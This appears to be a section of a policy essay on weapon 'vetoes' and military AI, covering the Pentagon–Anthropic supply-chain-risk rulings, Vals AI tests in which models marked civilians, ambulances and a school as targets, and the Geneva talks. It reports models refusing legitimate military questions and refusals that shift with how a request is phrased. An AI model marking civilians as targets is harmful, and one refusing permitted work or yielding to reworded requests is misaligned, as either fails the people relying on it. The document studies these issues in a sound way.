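Two courts then reached opposite results, each on a different law. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, called the first designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had made it to punish Anthropic for its public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to stop it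 doing work the department considered authorised. The majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

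Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

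The Pentagon and Anthropic still describe the restrictions differently. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Those restrictions go far beyond the two limits in the company's petition. Michael may have been referring to Anthropic's rules for the general public, which are stricter than the terms it says it offered the government.

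The ruling could affect suppliers of vetoes if it stands. A company that adds its own hard stop to a weapon is also preventing the military from doing something it considers authorised. A cautious supplier would therefore want the contract to specify the veto in detail, including what triggers it and who can override it.

### Contract limits and refused requests

Anthropic's two limits were contract terms. A customer can read such terms before signing and go to another supplier if it finds them unacceptable. The terms don't physically stop a customer from breaking them, so the supplier has to discover the breach and then complain or withdraw the service.

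A model can also refuse a single request because of how its developers trained it. The user may discover the refusal only during an operation, and the developers may not have intended it. The Washington court relied on both kinds of restriction. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court cited tasks Claude had reportedly refused to do for the government, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after deployment. The judges thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

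A military planner has reason to worry about both Anthropic's contract terms and unexpected refusals, since either could leave staff without a tool they were counting on. But they raise different questions of responsibility, because Anthropic chose its terms openly and can be asked to defend them, while an unexpected refusal may be a mistake that nobody chose.

A refusal by a language model also differs from a machine veto. If the model declines to mark targets in a photograph, the crew can mark them by hand and fire, whereas a MinAI bomb would prevent the attack. Models also often refuse because of the subject of a request, not because a particular building is a hospital. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) complain that current models refuse many legitimate military questions, especially about violence, terrorism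 and military technology. Such refusals can even endanger civilians, because a model that refuses to examine a battlefield image can't warn anyone about an ambulance in it.

### The Vals tests

In November 2026 the evaluation company Vals AI tested whether leading AI models would refuse to help find targets. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes three kinds of test. For the first, the researchers built a computer-generated battlefield in eastern Ukraine with soldiers, civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances. They asked the models to mark targets in images taken from almost 200 camera positions.

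In the second, a model reviewed a long series of drone images and reported whether it could see people. Each time it reported people, the researchers simulated a strike and showed it the result. In the third, models marked and ranked targets in real satellite images of Minab, where a school hit by a strike in February stands beside a military compound. The researchers never asked a model to decide whether to strike, which models typically refuse to do.

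The models rarely refused, and no automated filter blocked any request. Vals says models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. In one scene, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 drew boxes around about 14 civilians, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. Most models in the second test continued after seeing casualties. Opus 5.5 stopped in one run, but only after helping to identify four adults and two small children for simulated strikes (NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*).

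Under ordinary instructions, Opus 5.5 marked the Minab school in 22 of 32 trials, or 69 percent (IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*). That was double the rate of any other company's model, and OpenAI's three models never marked it. With so few trials, the true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be between about 51 and 82 percent. The researchers counted a trial whenever a box covered the school or a marked point fell inside its outline (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*). This scoring may have been a little harsh, since a box drawn carelessly around the neighbouring compound might have counted.

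Anthropic replied that the uses in the report clearly broke its rules and that it had already started building more safeguards. Vals acknowledges that it didn't specifically evaluate targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of war, or how models perform in real US military work. The results also don't show that Claude helped choose the school for the real strike.

Whether a model refused depended heavily on how the researchers presented the request, which is a good reason not to rely on refusals to protect civilians. An operator determined to fire could often get a different answer by asking differently. A weapon's veto should depend on what is at the target, however the operator describes it.

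The tests also showed how quickly a supplier's restrictions can change. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6 percent of its responses to satellite images. Opus 5.5 did so in 92 percent. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok models fell from 44 to 13 percent. The Vals researchers link the change in Claude to a new version of Anthropic's document on how the model should behave. The timing fits, but the models also changed in many other ways. A military that relied on a model's training for restraint would have had to repeat its tests with every new version.

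Choosing a supplier can also have legal consequences. In the simulated conflicts of *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, which used older models, LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. An official who picks one of these models for its price or speed is also choosing how often it will recommend attacks on civilians. These results are only a rough guide to actual use. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current tests reveal little about how AI systems behave in a military hierarchy under pressure, where tired officers may defer to them.

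### The Geneva talks

States could settle some of these questions in a treaty. They have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A review conference in November 2026 ended with a compromise under which a group of government experts will develop an instrument over the next two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)).

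About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and because the convention works by consensus, a single state can block a decision. The ICRC regretted the outcome. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

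News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the experts had already agreed on some elements of an instrument before the conference. Their 2023 conclusions come closest to built-in protection for civilians. In them, the experts said that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets a weapon can engage, as well as how long and where it operates. But these limits apply to weapons that select their own targets. None of the main proposals reported from the conference would require software that checks a target a human has chosen.

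A machine veto might fit better into the UN's wider talks on military AI. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for the June round of these talks, covers AI that influences whom militaries target and how they weigh expected harm to civilians. A veto affects the same decisions even when a human makes them.

The 1980 convention already requires a protective mechanism in some weapons. Its protocol on mines, as amended in 1996, requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves. No more than 10 percent may fail to do so within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. A rule on vetoes could similarly set a maximum rate of missed vetoes for a list of emblems. Compliance would be harder to test, though, because dust or an enemy's disguise can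 prevent software from recognising a red cross but doesn't affect a mine's timer.

### Elected governments and private companies

The Pentagon reasonably argues that an elected government should decide how its armed forces fight. Voters can remove a government but not a software supplier. Since Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, its managers have also had to answer to public investors, who may care more about its income than about civilians in a war zone. In *Anthropic's prospectus*, Overton (2026) sees troubling implications for warfare in what the company told those investors about the limits of its safeguards.

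Terms that allow "any lawful use" leave a government's own lawyers to judge what is lawful, often in secret. The people most likely to die from a missed veto are foreigners who can't vote in that government's elections. A supplier's refusal to take part is one of the few outside checks on such decisions, but it is unreliable because the company can change its terms or models whenever it likes.

Separating reliability from policy could resolve part of the disagreement. An aircraft manufacturer can say that a jet is unsafe above a certain speed without taking over a country's defence policy. Likewise, a supplier can say that its software doesn't recognise red crosses at night and refuse to certify it for that use. Whether a hospital deserves protection is a matter for the law, and the supplier shouldn't be able to change the list of protected objects on its own.

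Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the dispute's focus on companies' "red lines" distracts from the more basic problem that generative AI is inaccurate. If she is right, published error rates would be more useful than a company's promise to refuse certain uses.

Governments may also worry about restraining themselves when their enemies don't. The law of war largely rules out this argument, because an enemy's crimes don't remove the duty to spare hospitals and civilians. A correct veto only prevents attacks that were already forbidden. The military disadvantage comes from false vetoes, which block lawful attacks, and an enemy that forges protective emblems would cause more of them even if it had signed a treaty.

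A common standard would still let allied aircraft that fly together respond to the same symbols, and let smaller countries share the cost of testing. Hiebert argues that middle powers should promote responsible use of military AI while the biggest militaries lose interest. Australia and Germany, where researchers proposed MinAI and the radio emblem, could agree on test images and acceptable error rates with a few partners and require them in their own weapons contracts, without needing the consent of every state in Geneva.
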